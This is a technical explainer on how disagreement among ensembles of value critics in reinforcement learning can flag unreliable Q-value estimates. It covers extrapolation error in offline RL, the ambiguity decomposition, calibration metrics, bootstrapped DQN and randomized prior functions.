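# Ensemble disagreement as a detector of unreliable value estimates

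## Value estimates beyond the training data

Ensemble disagreement is the difference between the predictions of several neural networks trained on the same task. A large difference is a reason to doubt all of the predictions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards, use it to check value estimates, which are predictions of how much reward will follow from an action. The agent relies on these estimates to choose actions, but they can be badly wrong in situations missing from the training data.

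### Q-values and Bellman targets

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in a state s (for example, the joint angles and speeds of a robot), takes an action a, receives a reward r, which is a single number, and moves to a next state s′. A policy, written π, is the rule that picks the action in each state. The agent tries to maximize the sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps away is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

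The true value of an action in a state is the average discounted sum of rewards the agent receives if it takes that action and then follows its policy. A critic is a network that predicts this value. Its prediction, Q(s, a), is called the value estimate, or Q-value.

Critics usually learn from single steps instead of whole episodes. For each recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), training moves Q(s, a) towards the Bellman target:

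y = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

The first term is the reward the agent received. The second is the critic's estimate for the next state, taken at the action the policy would choose. Most algorithms compute this estimate with a slightly outdated copy of the critic, so that the target does not shift at every update. In Q-learning, the policy takes the action with the highest estimate, so the second term becomes γ times the maximum of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′. Continuous actions, such as the settings of a robot's motors, cannot all be listed, so a second network, the actor, learns to output actions with high critic estimates.

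### How one bad estimate spreads

The target can be unreliable because of π(s′). The reward and both states come from the data, but the action comes from the policy and may never have been tried in that state. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, coined the term "extrapolation error" for the unrealistic values that critics assign to such unseen state-action pairs. They attribute it to missing data, to having too few recorded transitions to represent a random environment, and to a training loss that weights transitions by their frequency in the dataset, regardless of which ones the policy will encounter.

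An invented example shows how missing data can lead to a wrong value estimate. A robot can leave its starting point at once for a reward of 2, or walk into a corridor and then to a ledge, with no reward for either step. At the ledge it can stop, for a reward of 1, or jump, which wrecks it and gives a reward of −5. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The dataset holds many records of leaving, walking and stopping, but none of jumping. A network outputs a number for any input, so it also gives the jump a value. Suppose that value is 10.

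| State and action | In the data? | True value under the best policy | Estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge, jump | no | −5 | 10 |
| Ledge, stop | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Corridor, walk | yes | 0.9 | 9 |
| Start, walk | yes | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| Start, leave | yes | 2 | 2 |

The jump has the highest estimated value at the ledge, 10, so the target for walking in the corridor is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. One step further back, the target is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The robot therefore turns down a certain reward of 2, walks to the ledge and jumps, for a discounted total of −4.05. Two of the three wrong estimates are for actions with plenty of data. The critic matches their targets exactly, so the training loss is zero even though the estimates are wrong.

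If the critic had instead underestimated the jump's value at −20, the policy would not have chosen it and the error would have done no harm. Fujimoto and colleagues argue more generally that extrapolation error is not necessarily biased upward, but a policy that picks the highest-valued actions turns it into a persistent overestimate. When there are thousands of untried actions, the one with the highest estimate is likely to rank first because its value was overestimated.

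Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put a bound on the spread. Let ζ_k be the total error of the estimates after k rounds of training, and δ_k the error that the critic makes in fitting the targets of round k. Then

ζ_k(s, a) ≤ δ_k(s, a) + γ max over a′ of E[ζ_{k−1}(s′, a′)]

where E averages over the possible next states. Each round inherits the worst error at the next state, discounted once, and adds a new one. If every round adds at most δ, the sum can build up to δ / (1 − γ), a hundred times δ at γ = 0.99. That is a ceiling and not a forecast. But δ_k is likely to be large at unseen actions, because training never reduces it there.

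Experiments show that these errors can be large. Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm with an actor and critics, on recordings of an expert controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The resulting policies earned negative returns while the critics' estimates were large and positive, and more data did not close the gap. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using the same algorithm and the same stored transitions, but only one agent acted in the simulator to collect the data. The other agent did worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the acting agent's stayed stable.

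### Why a fixed dataset cannot correct the error

The robot on the ledge could correct its estimate if it were free to act. It would jump once, record the −5, and train on it. The estimate for the jump would fall, and the maximum at the ledge would drop to 1. Over the next rounds, the corridor would return to 0.9 and the start to 0.81. The robot would then leave for its reward of 2. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even be useful in this setting, since they lead the agent to places where it has little data.

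Offline reinforcement learning removes that correction because the algorithm must produce a policy from a fixed dataset, without any further interaction. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), gives medical treatment as a case where this may be the only acceptable approach, since records of past patients exist but no clinic would let a half-trained policy experiment on new ones. No record of the jump will be added to the dataset, so the network's estimate of its value stays uncorrected.

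Levine and colleagues distinguish between unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states. During standard offline training, the critic evaluates only states from the dataset, so only the actions can be unfamiliar. Once the finished policy acts in the world, it can also drift into unfamiliar states. A detector that works in training has therefore not been tested on unfamiliar states.

One remedy is to forbid or penalize unfamiliar actions. *SMAC* (2026) lists the usual methods: training the policy to stay close to the data, keeping unseen actions out of the target, or lowering their value estimates. The drawback is that a policy kept close to mediocre data will be mediocre too. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, object that such methods discourage good unseen actions along with bad ones, even though a network can predict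 the values of some unseen actions with confidence. An algorithm that makes use of those predictions needs some way to tell a sound extrapolation from a guess.

### Several critics instead of one

Disagreement among the members of an ensemble is a candidate detector of unreliable value estimates. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) defines the simplest form, the deep ensemble, as one whose members share an architecture, dataset and training objective and differ only in their random starting weights. Training moves every member's estimates towards the data for recorded pairs of state and action. Pairs outside the data have no training target, so each member's estimate for them depends on its starting weights and on how it extends what it learned from the recorded pairs.

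Suppose five critics put the value of stopping at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the value of jumping at −2, 1, 4, 7 and 10. The mean for the jump is 4, which is still far too high and above the mean of 1 for stopping. But the standard deviation is about 4.2 for the jump and 0.06 for stopping. An agent that subtracts one standard deviation from each mean rates the jump at −0.2 and stopping at 0.94, so it stops.

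*Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general expectation that ensemble members will give similar values where data are plentiful and diverse values where data are scarce. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because nothing in it makes the members' estimates either converge or diverge away from the data. If five critics all wrongly valued the jump at about 10, their estimates would have little spread, and ensemble disagreement would not reveal the error.

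Disagreement is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and would shrink with more data. It is not meant to capture randomness in the outcomes. Suppose that stopping at the ledge gave a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The true value would still be 1, and with enough records every critic's estimate would be near 1, so the disagreement would vanish even though the reward was still random.

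Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, work with networks that each predict a mean and a variance. For an equal mixture of such members, their formula for the total variance amounts to

total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means

The coin flip would contribute 1 to the first term, and the five critics' split over the jump contributes 18 to the second. A standard critic outputs only an estimate of the mean, so only the second term is available. On a toy problem with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the spread of single-number predictions alone was a worse guide to uncertainty than the predictions of an ensemble whose members also learned the variance.

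Work on value ensembles uses the word "bootstrap" in two unrelated senses. In statistics, it means drawing a new dataset of N items from the original N with replacement. The chance that a given item appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 63 percent for large N, so each member of a bootstrapped ensemble trains on a somewhat different subset. In reinforcement learning, the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* defines bootstrapping as updating an estimate from other learned estimates, as happens with a Bellman target. The "bootstrapping error" of Kumar and colleagues is named for the reinforcement learning sense, while bootstrapped DQN, an early value ensemble, is named for the statistical one.

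Many so-called bootstrap ensembles don't resample the training data. Levine and colleagues report that earlier work found little benefit from resampling, since different starting weights already make the members differ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse, and they trained every member on all the data.

Agents can use ensemble disagreement in three ways. An agent that is still gathering data can explore by favouring actions on which its critics disagree. An offline agent can lower its value estimates for such actions, for instance by using the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation (a lower confidence bound) or, as SAC-N does, the smallest estimate in the ensemble. A deployed agent can stop or call for help when disagreement passes a threshold.

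Levine and colleagues argue that uncertainty estimates have to meet a much higher standard in offline learning than in exploration. For exploration, the range of values that an agent considers plausible only has to include good behaviour, even alongside a lot of bad behaviour, because the agent can tell them apart by trying them. Offline, the uncertainty estimate has to track how trustworthy each value estimate is. The policy exploits errors in the values if the uncertainty estimate is too small, and learns little if it is too large. Success in exploration is therefore weak evidence that disagreement will work offline.

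### The D4RL benchmark

Much of the evidence on offline methods comes from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a shared benchmark of datasets and simulated tasks. Each task pairs a fixed dataset, typically of about a million steps, with a simulator in which researchers run the finished policy. The most familiar tasks use the walking and running robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Their "random" datasets come from an untrained policy. For "medium", Fu and colleagues stopped training a SAC agent early and recorded a million steps of its behaviour. "Medium-replay" contains everything the agent experienced up to that point, and "medium-expert" mixes expert and weaker behaviour in equal parts.

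The AntMaze tasks are harder. A four-legged robot must cross a maze and earns a reward only when it reaches the goal. The recorded paths often lead somewhere else, so a good policy has to combine pieces of several paths.

Returns differ wildly in scale between tasks, so D4RL converts them to a common score:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the reference returns for HalfCheetah as −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135.0 for the expert. A return of about 5,927 therefore scores 50, and each point equals about 124 units of return. Scores can exceed 100 because the expert on the robot tasks is a trained SAC agent rather than a theoretical optimum.

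Fu and colleagues warn that researchers often tune their algorithms by running them in the simulator, which inflates the results because a truly offline user could not do this. Also, the score measures how well the final policy acts, so a method can score well even if its disagreement tracks the true error poorly. A more direct test is to run the policy in the simulator from a given state and action, add up the discounted rewards, and compare the sum with the critics' predictions.

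## What disagreement can reveal about error

The error in each critic's estimate has a part shared across the ensemble and a part specific to that critic. Disagreement among the critics depends only on the specific parts. A short calculation separates the two parts and shows what an agent can and can't conclude from disagreement.

### Shared and individual error

Take one state and action with true value q. Let Q_i be the estimate of member i, out of N members, and let Q̄ be the mean of all the estimates. The error of member i is

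Q_i − q = (Q̄ − q) + (Q_i − Q̄)

The first bracket is the shared error, which is the error of the mean and is the same for every member. The second bracket is the member's individual error, the difference between its estimate and the mean. Individual errors always average to zero because estimates above the mean balance those below it.

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives

average of (Q_i − q)² = (Q̄ − q)² + 2(Q̄ − q) × average of (Q_i − Q̄) + average of (Q_i − Q̄)²

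The middle term is zero, which leaves

members' average squared error = squared error of their mean + their variance

This is the ambiguity decomposition, which Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived for ensembles of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. They called the variance "ambiguity". The result follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any single input and any set of predictors, however they learned, provided that the error is squared error and the ensemble averages its members. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) complain in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work.

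An agent can compute the variance of the members' estimates for any action, even an untried one, because it uses only those estimates. The shared error also depends on the true value, which the agent does not know. If every estimate rose by 1,000, the variance would not change.

### Two ensembles with the same wrong mean

Suppose an action has a true value of 10, and two ensembles of five critics evaluate it. The estimates are close together in one ensemble and scattered in the other.

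| | Agreeing critics | Scattered critics |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 48, 50, 51, 50, 51 | 10, 90, 30, 70, 50 |
| Mean | 50 | 50 |
| Squared error of the mean | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Variance | 1.2 | 800 |
| Members' average squared error | 1,601.2 | 2,400 |
| Standard deviation | 1.1 | 28.3 |
| Smallest estimate | 48 | 10 |
| Mean minus two standard deviations | 47.8 | −6.6 |

Both means are 40 too high, but only the scattered critics disagree enough to indicate a problem. Subtracting two standard deviations from their mean gives an estimate below the true value, and their smallest estimate happens to be exactly right. For the agreeing critics, neither subtracting two standard deviations nor taking the smallest estimate removes more than 2.2 of the 40 points. A larger penalty would not help much. To bring the agreeing critics' lower bound down to 10, the agent would have to subtract about 36.5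 standard deviations, which would put the scattered critics' bound near −983.

When members disagree strongly, some of them must be wrong. If two members estimate 10 and 90, at least one is off by 40 or more, whatever the true value is. In general, the members' average squared error equals their variance plus the squared error of their mean, so it is at least as large as their variance. Krogh and Vedelsby drew this conclusion and added that low disagreement does not have to mean low error, since strongly biased networks agree even outside the training set.

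But high disagreement does not prove that the mean is wrong. If each of the scattered estimates were 40 lower, they would be −30, 50, −10, 30 and 10. Their variance would still be 800, but their mean would be 10, the true value. Disagreement would then raise a false alarm, and a cautious offline agent might reject a good action. The smallest estimate, −30, would be off by 40. Its squared error of 1,600 would be twice the members' average of 800, whereas the mean's squared error can never exceed that average.

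The decomposition implies that, for a given average error of the members, more disagreement makes the mean *more* accurate, which is why Krogh and Vedelsby wanted their networks to disagree. Disagreement can still be a warning because the members' average error differs from one input to the next. Where data are scarce, the members' errors tend to grow, and their disagreement may grow too. Whether the error of the mean also grows must be tested empirically, because it does not follow from the decomposition.

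Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks on 200 examples of a square wave, holding out a different 40 for each network. They described the correlation between error and ambiguity, their term for disagreement among the networks, as quite strong but not perfect. In a related test, they chose each new training example from 800 random inputs, taking the one on which the networks disagreed most. The ensemble learned the curve significantly better this way than with randomly chosen examples. However, these networks learned from correct values of the curve, whereas a critic learns from Bellman targets that contain its own or other critics' estimates.

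### Why adding members does not remove shared error

A larger ensemble averages out its members' individual errors, but errors they share can remain. Wood and colleagues show that when all members belong to one model family, such as networks with the same architecture, the ensemble has the same bias as a single member. Bias here means the error that would remain after averaging over infinitely many training runs.

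A formula by Ueda and Nakano, which Wood and colleagues restate, makes this more exact. Imagine training the whole ensemble many times over. Let V be the variance of one member's estimate between repetitions, and C the average covariance of two members, meaning how far their estimates move up and down together. Then

expected squared error of the mean = bias² + V/N + (1 − 1/N) × C

Adding members shrinks only the V/N term towards zero. For members of the same kind, the expected variance inside the ensemble follows from the same quantities:

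expected variance among the members = (1 − 1/N) × (V − C)

Expected disagreement does not depend on the critics' shared bias, and it falls as the covariance between their estimates rises. Suppose each estimate has variance V = 900, each pair has covariance C = 800, and the bias is zero. A very large ensemble would then show a standard deviation of about 10, the square root of V − C, while its mean would typically miss the true value by about 28, the square root of C. Critics that learn from the same data in the same way are likely to make correlated errors like these.

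Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, used a toy problem to show that ensemble disagreement can miss both bias and the variation that comes from training on different datasets. The true curve has sharp wiggles on the left, where the data contain almost no noise. Regularization, which keeps networks from fitting the data too closely, made the ensemble miss the curve there, yet its members hardly disagreed. In another test, they drew 20 datasets from the same source and trained networks from 10 random starts on each. The predictions varied more than those of an ordinary ensemble of 10 networks all trained on one dataset. The researchers advise treating such uncertainty estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

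Held-out data are of limited use for checking an offline critic. Records set aside from the robot's dataset would contain no jumps from the ledge either, so they could not expose an overestimate of jumping shared across the ensemble. *DEUP* (2021) argues that such bias should still count as epistemic uncertainty, because more data would reduce it. It proposes training a second model to predict the first one's errors, but this also requires some observed errors.

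Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, derive the same identity for critics that help decide whether a robot's policy is ready for use. Their overview of the theory then omits a term and equates the variance with the whole squared prediction error. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they acknowledge that low variance is not enough to show that conditions are familiar, and that all the critics may converge on one biased estimate. The omission matters because their method approves a policy when disagreement is low, an inference the identity does not support. However, they train the critics to disagree on data from altered simulations, so agreement should be more informative than in an ordinary ensemble, at least for changes similar to the simulated ones.

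### Ranking, calibration and coverage

Disagreement cannot equal the error in every case, so researchers ask whether it tracks the error well enough to be useful. They can test ranking, calibration or coverage, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others.

**Ranking** means that worse estimates show more disagreement. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which sorts the estimates once by disagreement and once by absolute error, then correlates their positions in the two lists. A value of 1 means the lists have the same order, and 0 means no relation. Only the order matters, so an ensemble whose standard deviations are all ten times too small can still rank its errors perfectly.

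Even correct uncertainty estimates correlate imperfectly with the size of the errors. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) simulated errors whose spread matched the stated uncertainty. The rank correlation was only about 0.55, because an uncertain prediction can still be nearly right by luck. It fell to 0.31 when they limited the uncertainties to a threefold range, which they considered realistic for chemical data. Correlations are hard to interpret without such a reference point. They cite one group that took values between 0.2 and 0.65 as a sign of a useful measure, and another that took 0.52 as a reason for caution. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest simulating the correlation that correct uncertainties would produce and comparing the observed one with it.

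**Calibration** means that the disagreement has the right size. By the definition in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019), the mean squared error of all predictions with standard deviation σ should be σ². If an ensemble's standard deviation is 28 for a thousand different actions, the root mean squared error of its mean estimates for those actions should also be about 28. To test this, researchers sort the predictions into bins by standard deviation and compare the two quantities in each bin. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) gives the usual summary, the expected normalized calibration error:

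ENCE = average over bins of |RMV − RMSE| / RMV

RMV is the square root of the mean variance in a bin, and RMSE is the root mean squared error. A bin with an RMV of 5 and an RMSE of 10 contributes 1, and a perfectly calibrated bin contributes 0.

The bins matter because opposite mistakes can cancel. Rasmussen and colleagues made simulated errors 25 percent too large where uncertainty was low and 20 percent too small where it was high. A popular measure of overall calibration stayed close to zero, but the comparison by bins revealed the mismatch. Even good calibration within bins does not guarantee that the uncertainty is useful. If an ensemble gave every action the same standard deviation, and that number matched its overall error, the ENCE would be zero, but the agent could not use the standard deviation to tell a good estimate from a bad one.

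The error of a value estimate should be measured against the true value, not the return of a single run, before it is compared with ensemble disagreement. When outcomes are random, the randomness in a single return adds to the measured error and makes a correctly sized disagreement look too small. Averaging the returns of many simulator runs from the same state and action reduces this problem.

*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) uses a different condition for classifiers, requiring the variance of a set of predictions to equal the expected squared error of the individual predictions, not of their mean. By the ambiguity decomposition, this is possible only if the mean has no error. Hoarau measures the mean's error against the average outcome over all inputs that receive the same set of predictions, so errors at single inputs can cancel out, and a model that meets the condition can still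 be wrong about a particular input.

**Coverage** means that the lower bound lies below the true value as often as intended. If the errors of the mean were normally distributed with the stated standard deviation, the mean minus two standard deviations would lie below the true value about 98 percent of the time. In the example above, the scattered critics' bound lies below the true value, but the agreeing critics' bound does not. Subtracting a huge amount from every estimate easily achieves coverage, so *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering* (Greenman, Amini and Yang, 2025) also measured the width of the intervals around each prediction. Of the seven methods it compared, few combined high coverage with narrow intervals. Ensembles were often among the most accurate neural networks but also among the worst calibrated.

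### Which property each use needs

An agent that explores by looking for informative actions only has to rank them by uncertainty. Greenman and colleagues found that better calibration did not necessarily help a model choose useful training examples.

An alarm in a deployed agent also depends on ranking and a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold from the disagreement they observe in familiar situations, without knowing how large an error a given standard deviation indicates. They need calibration only if the threshold must represent a particular size of error. Any threshold above the ensemble's normal level of disagreement would miss the critics in the example, because they agree.

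An offline agent that relies on a lower confidence bound needs coverage for the actions its policy prefers, not just on average. Suppose the bound lies below the true value for 98 percent of 1,000 untried actions. The policy tends to pick from the other 20 or so, whose bounds are too high. Greenman and colleagues recommend prioritizing high coverage over narrow intervals when the stakes are high.

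For such an agent, a steady ratio between disagreement and error matters more than exact calibration. If the standard deviation were always a fifth of the error, the designer could multiply it by five to estimate the error. In the example, the error is 36.5 standard deviations for the agreeing critics and 1.4 for the scattered ones, so no single multiple works for both. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares disagreement with true error for learned models of the environment, and experiments of this kind can show how much the ratio varies in practice.

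## How bootstrapped DQN and prior functions create disagreement

Ordinary training does not make critics disagree about actions missing from the data, so the designer of an ensemble has to build in differences between them. Bootstrapped DQN does this with random starting weights, separate training targets and, optionally, a different subset of the data for each member. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as an exploration method, and most of the paper's evidence concerns how fast an agent learns, not whether its critics disagree where they are wrong. A later version added fixed random functions, called prior functions, because the original ensemble could agree about states the agent had never visited.

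### One head for a whole episode

The deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning, usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. This works badly when a reward lies at the end of a long sequence of actions. If an agent must choose correctly between two actions 20 times in a row, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. Osband and colleagues wanted "deep" exploration, in which the agent sticks to a plan for many steps to reach a place it knows little about.

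Their algorithm works as follows:

1. A shared trunk of network layers processes the input, then splits into K heads. Each head outputs its own value estimate for every action.
2. At the start of an episode, the agent picks one head at random. It takes the action that this head rates highest at every step until the episode ends.
3. The agent stores each transition together with a mask, a list of K ones and zeros that marks which heads may train on it. Each entry is 1 with probability p.
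4. Training draws random batches of stored transitions. Each head that may use a transition moves towards its own Bellman target, which comes from an older copy of the same head.

This approximates Thompson sampling, which balances exploration and reward by drawing one hypothesis from those that are still plausible and acting as if it were true. Suppose one of ten heads overrates a distant, unvisited state. When the agent picks that head, it spends a whole episode trying to reach the state and records what it finds there. The other heads can then learn from the same record. For the agent to explore a direction, it is enough that some head overrates it, even if no head is right at first.

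### The chain and the Atari games

Osband and colleagues tested this on chains of N states, with N greater than 3. The agent starts near the left end, and each episode lasts N + 9 steps. The best policy moves right at every step and earns a reward of 10. They counted a chain as learned once the agent had completed 100 episodes with that reward, and they ran each algorithm for 2,000 episodes with three random seeds per chain length. For any strategy without deep exploration, the expected learning time is at least

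99 + 2^(N−11) episodes

That is 611 episodes for 20 states and 2,147 for 22, which is more than the experiment allowed. Only bootstrapped DQN's median learning time grew gradually as the chains got longer.

Two of the failed agents used the same network architecture. One picked a new head at every step, and the other chose each action by a majority vote of the heads. So besides having several different estimates, the agent had to follow one of them for a whole episode.

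On 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN with 10 heads reached human performance 30 percent faster on average than DQN and used less than 20 percent more computing time. Its peak scores were roughly similar to DQN's. Better exploration did not solve the hardest games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare, the agent reached the first key after 20 million frames, while DQN received no reward in 200 million. But the agent failed to learn properly from the experience, and its best score was 100, compared with 4,753 for a human.

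Osband and colleagues suggested a use closer to error detection, in which the heads vote on actions and a split vote could warn of a poorly understood action where mistakes are dangerous. In videos of play, they found that the heads agreed at crucial moments and differed where the choice mattered less. This is encouraging, but a vote only compares actions, so heads with accurate estimates may still split when two actions are almost equally good.

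### Why the share of data hardly mattered

The masks were meant to imitate the statistical bootstrap. With p = 0.5, each head trains on about half of the transitions, and with p = 1, every head trains on all of them. Osband and colleagues found that bootstrapped DQN learned about equally well whatever the value of p, and always better than DQN. Because a lower p requires more training passes, they chose p = 1 for the Atari games, their main experiment, which means the heads there were not bootstrapped in the statistical sense.

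They found this strange because resampling had been essential in their regression test, which fitted 50 networks to 20 noisy points. One likely reason is that Atari games are deterministic. Resampling shows how much an estimate depends on which noisy observations are in the data, but in a deterministic game the same action in the same state always has the same result. DQN also changes its policy slowly, so heads trained on half the data each would still learn from largely the same experience.

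The remaining diversity came from the heads' different random starting weights and their separate targets, so small initial differences could grow. Osband and colleagues were surprised that this was enough and warned that it would not work in every situation.

The shared trunk saves computation and lets all heads benefit from the same learned features, but sharing features also limits how much the heads can differ. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes an extreme case in classifiers for remote sensing, where the trunk is frozen and all the heads train on the same labels with the same objective. Their predictions can become highly correlated even though their weights differ. Bootstrapped DQN is less prone to this because its trunk keeps learning and its heads have separate targets.

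Ensemble members do not always need random starts to disagree. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), several language-model policies began with identical weights but trained separately on different parts of the data. One measure of the differences between their answers rose from 0.026 to 0.087 during training. These were policies rather than critics, but the result suggests splitting the data can matter more when members have no other source of difference.

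### When every member predicts zero

Random initialization and masks can't be relied on to make the heads disagree when the agent has not yet found a reward. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) pointed out in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the ensemble may then learn to predict zero for every state. A head that does this matches its Bellman targets exactly, since they are zero too. Masks don't help, because every subset of the data contains only zero rewards.

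The random starting weights give the heads different estimates at first, but as training pulls those estimates to zero at visited states, it can pull them to zero elsewhere too. The heads would then agree even on states the agent has never visited. An agent that explores based on disagreement would have no reason to seek out those states, and a detector based on disagreement would fail to flag them.

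Osband and colleagues showed the effect on a small regression problem with 11 evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1. The target was 5 at the last input and 0 at all the others. Networks that differed only in their random initial weights barely disagreed anywhere, even far outside the data. Resampling produced wide disagreement to the right of the data, because a resample of 11 points leaves out the only nonzero one about 35 percent of the time. The resampled networks still agreed almost perfectly to the left, where all the nearby targets were zero.

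### Adding a fixed random function

The 2018 remedy gives each member a prior function, a random network that training never changes. Member k's estimate is the sum

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + p_k(s, a)

where f_k is the trainable network and p_k the prior function. The algorithm draws a different p_k for each member, gives the member its own noisy or resampled version of the data, and trains f_k so that the *sum* fits. Where there are data, f_k learns to cancel p_k and the members come to agree. Elsewhere, f_k has no target that would make it cancel p_k, so the members' estimates can stay apart.

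In Q-learning, each member also uses its own sum in place of the ordinary estimate in the Bellman target. Even if every observed reward is zero, some members will probably give an unvisited state a positive value. An agent following one of those members then has a reason to visit that state.

Osband and colleagues proved that a version of this procedure is exact for linear models with Gaussian noise. Suppose each observation is y = x·θ plus noise of variance σ², where θ is an unknown list of weights. Before seeing any data, the modeller assumes that each weight is normally distributed with variance λ. To create one member, draw weights θ̃ from this prior distribution and add fresh noise of variance σ² to every observation, which gives ỹ_i. Then find the correction w that minimizes

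sum over i of (ỹ_i − x_i·θ̃ − x_i·w)² + (σ²/λ) × ‖w‖²

The weights θ̃ + w are an exact random draw from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of θ given the prior and the data. A large enough set of members therefore has the same standard deviation as the posterior. This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, and Osband and colleagues describe the linear result as a sanity check.

The robot on the ledge can serve as an example. Suppose each action has one unknown weight, its average reward, and the prior for both has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 (λ = 25). The data contain four records of stopping, with an average reward of 1 and noise of variance 1, and no records of jumping. For an action with n records, minimizing the expression above gives

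member's estimate = (n × average perturbed reward + 0.04 × prior value) / (n + 0.04)

where 0.04 is σ²/λ. Three members might look like this:

| Member | Prior value, stop | Average perturbed reward, stop | Final estimate, stop | Prior value, jump | Final estimate, jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.22 | −7 | −7 |
| 2 | −4 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.1 | 1.15 | 5 | 5 |

Stopping has four records, so the prior values barely affect its estimates. For jumping, n is zero, so each member's estimate is its prior value. With many members, the standard deviation of the estimates would approach 0.50 for stopping and 5 for jumping, the same as in the posterior.

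### Tests with and without priors

The main experiment used a harder version of the chain, an N by N grid that later work calls DeepSea. The agent drops one row per step and moves left or right, and the action that moves it right varies randomly from cell to cell. Each move to the right subtracts 0.01/N from the total reward, and the only positive reward, 1, is at the far right. The best policy gets a total of 0.99, and every other policy gets zero or less.

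Osband and colleagues ran ensembles of 20 networks on grids from N = 5 to N = 60, with five seeds and up to 500,000 episodes. They compared an ensemble without priors, one whose training pulled the weights back towards their random starting values, and one with prior functions. All three beat random exploration by a wide margin, but only the ensemble with prior functions scaled well to large grids. Its learning time grew roughly with N³, so learning took about eight times as long when the grid's size doubled. With random exploration, each additional row doubles the time. Pulling weights towards their starting values also gives an exact posterior in the linear case, but it barely helped here. The researchers suspect that in large networks this pull has little effect on the outputs.

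The same pattern appeared in a task where a cart must swing up a hanging pole and balance it. The agent receives a small penalty for moving the cart and a reward only when the pole is upright and centred. Only the ensemble with prior functions ever achieved a positive total reward. Prior functions also made a critical difference in *Montezuma's Revenge*, in results averaged over three seeds.

Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, repeated the DeepSea test at N = 20 with a different kind of prior. The agent has a single network, which it trains before each episode on randomly reweighted real transitions mixed with invented ones, whose states, actions and rewards are random. The invented transitions serve as the prior function. The agent solved the task in all 10 runs with them, taking about 600 episodes on average,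 compared with about 5,200 for bootstrapped DQN with prior functions. It failed in all 10 runs without them because reweighting real data that contain no reward gave it no reward to pursue, as expected from the argument about zeros.

An agent with only one network at a time has no other ensemble members to compare it with, so it cannot use disagreement to detect errors. To measure uncertainty in a separate regression test, Vashishtha had to train 10 networks.

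### The prior decides how much members disagree

In the ledge example, the standard deviation of 5 for jumping came entirely from the designer's choice of prior. The mean estimate is 0 and the true value is −5, so the error equals one standard deviation. If the designer had chosen a prior with a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean would still be 0, but the error would be ten standard deviations. The designer could not use the dataset to tell which prior was better, because it contains no jumps.

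For neural networks, the designer also chooses the scale of the prior functions. In the pole task, Osband and colleagues found that the agent settled on keeping the cart still, for a total reward of zero, when the scale was small, and took longer to overcome the prior when it was large. They could find a good scale by running the agent at several, which isn't possible when the agent learns offline.

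The shape of the prior also affects disagreement. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles on three tight clusters of points. Between the clusters, the members of both an ordinary ensemble and one with the usual random-network priors disagreed little, although their predictions were inaccurate. The random networks were almost straight lines over the range of the data, so training that cancelled them at two clusters also largely cancelled them in between.

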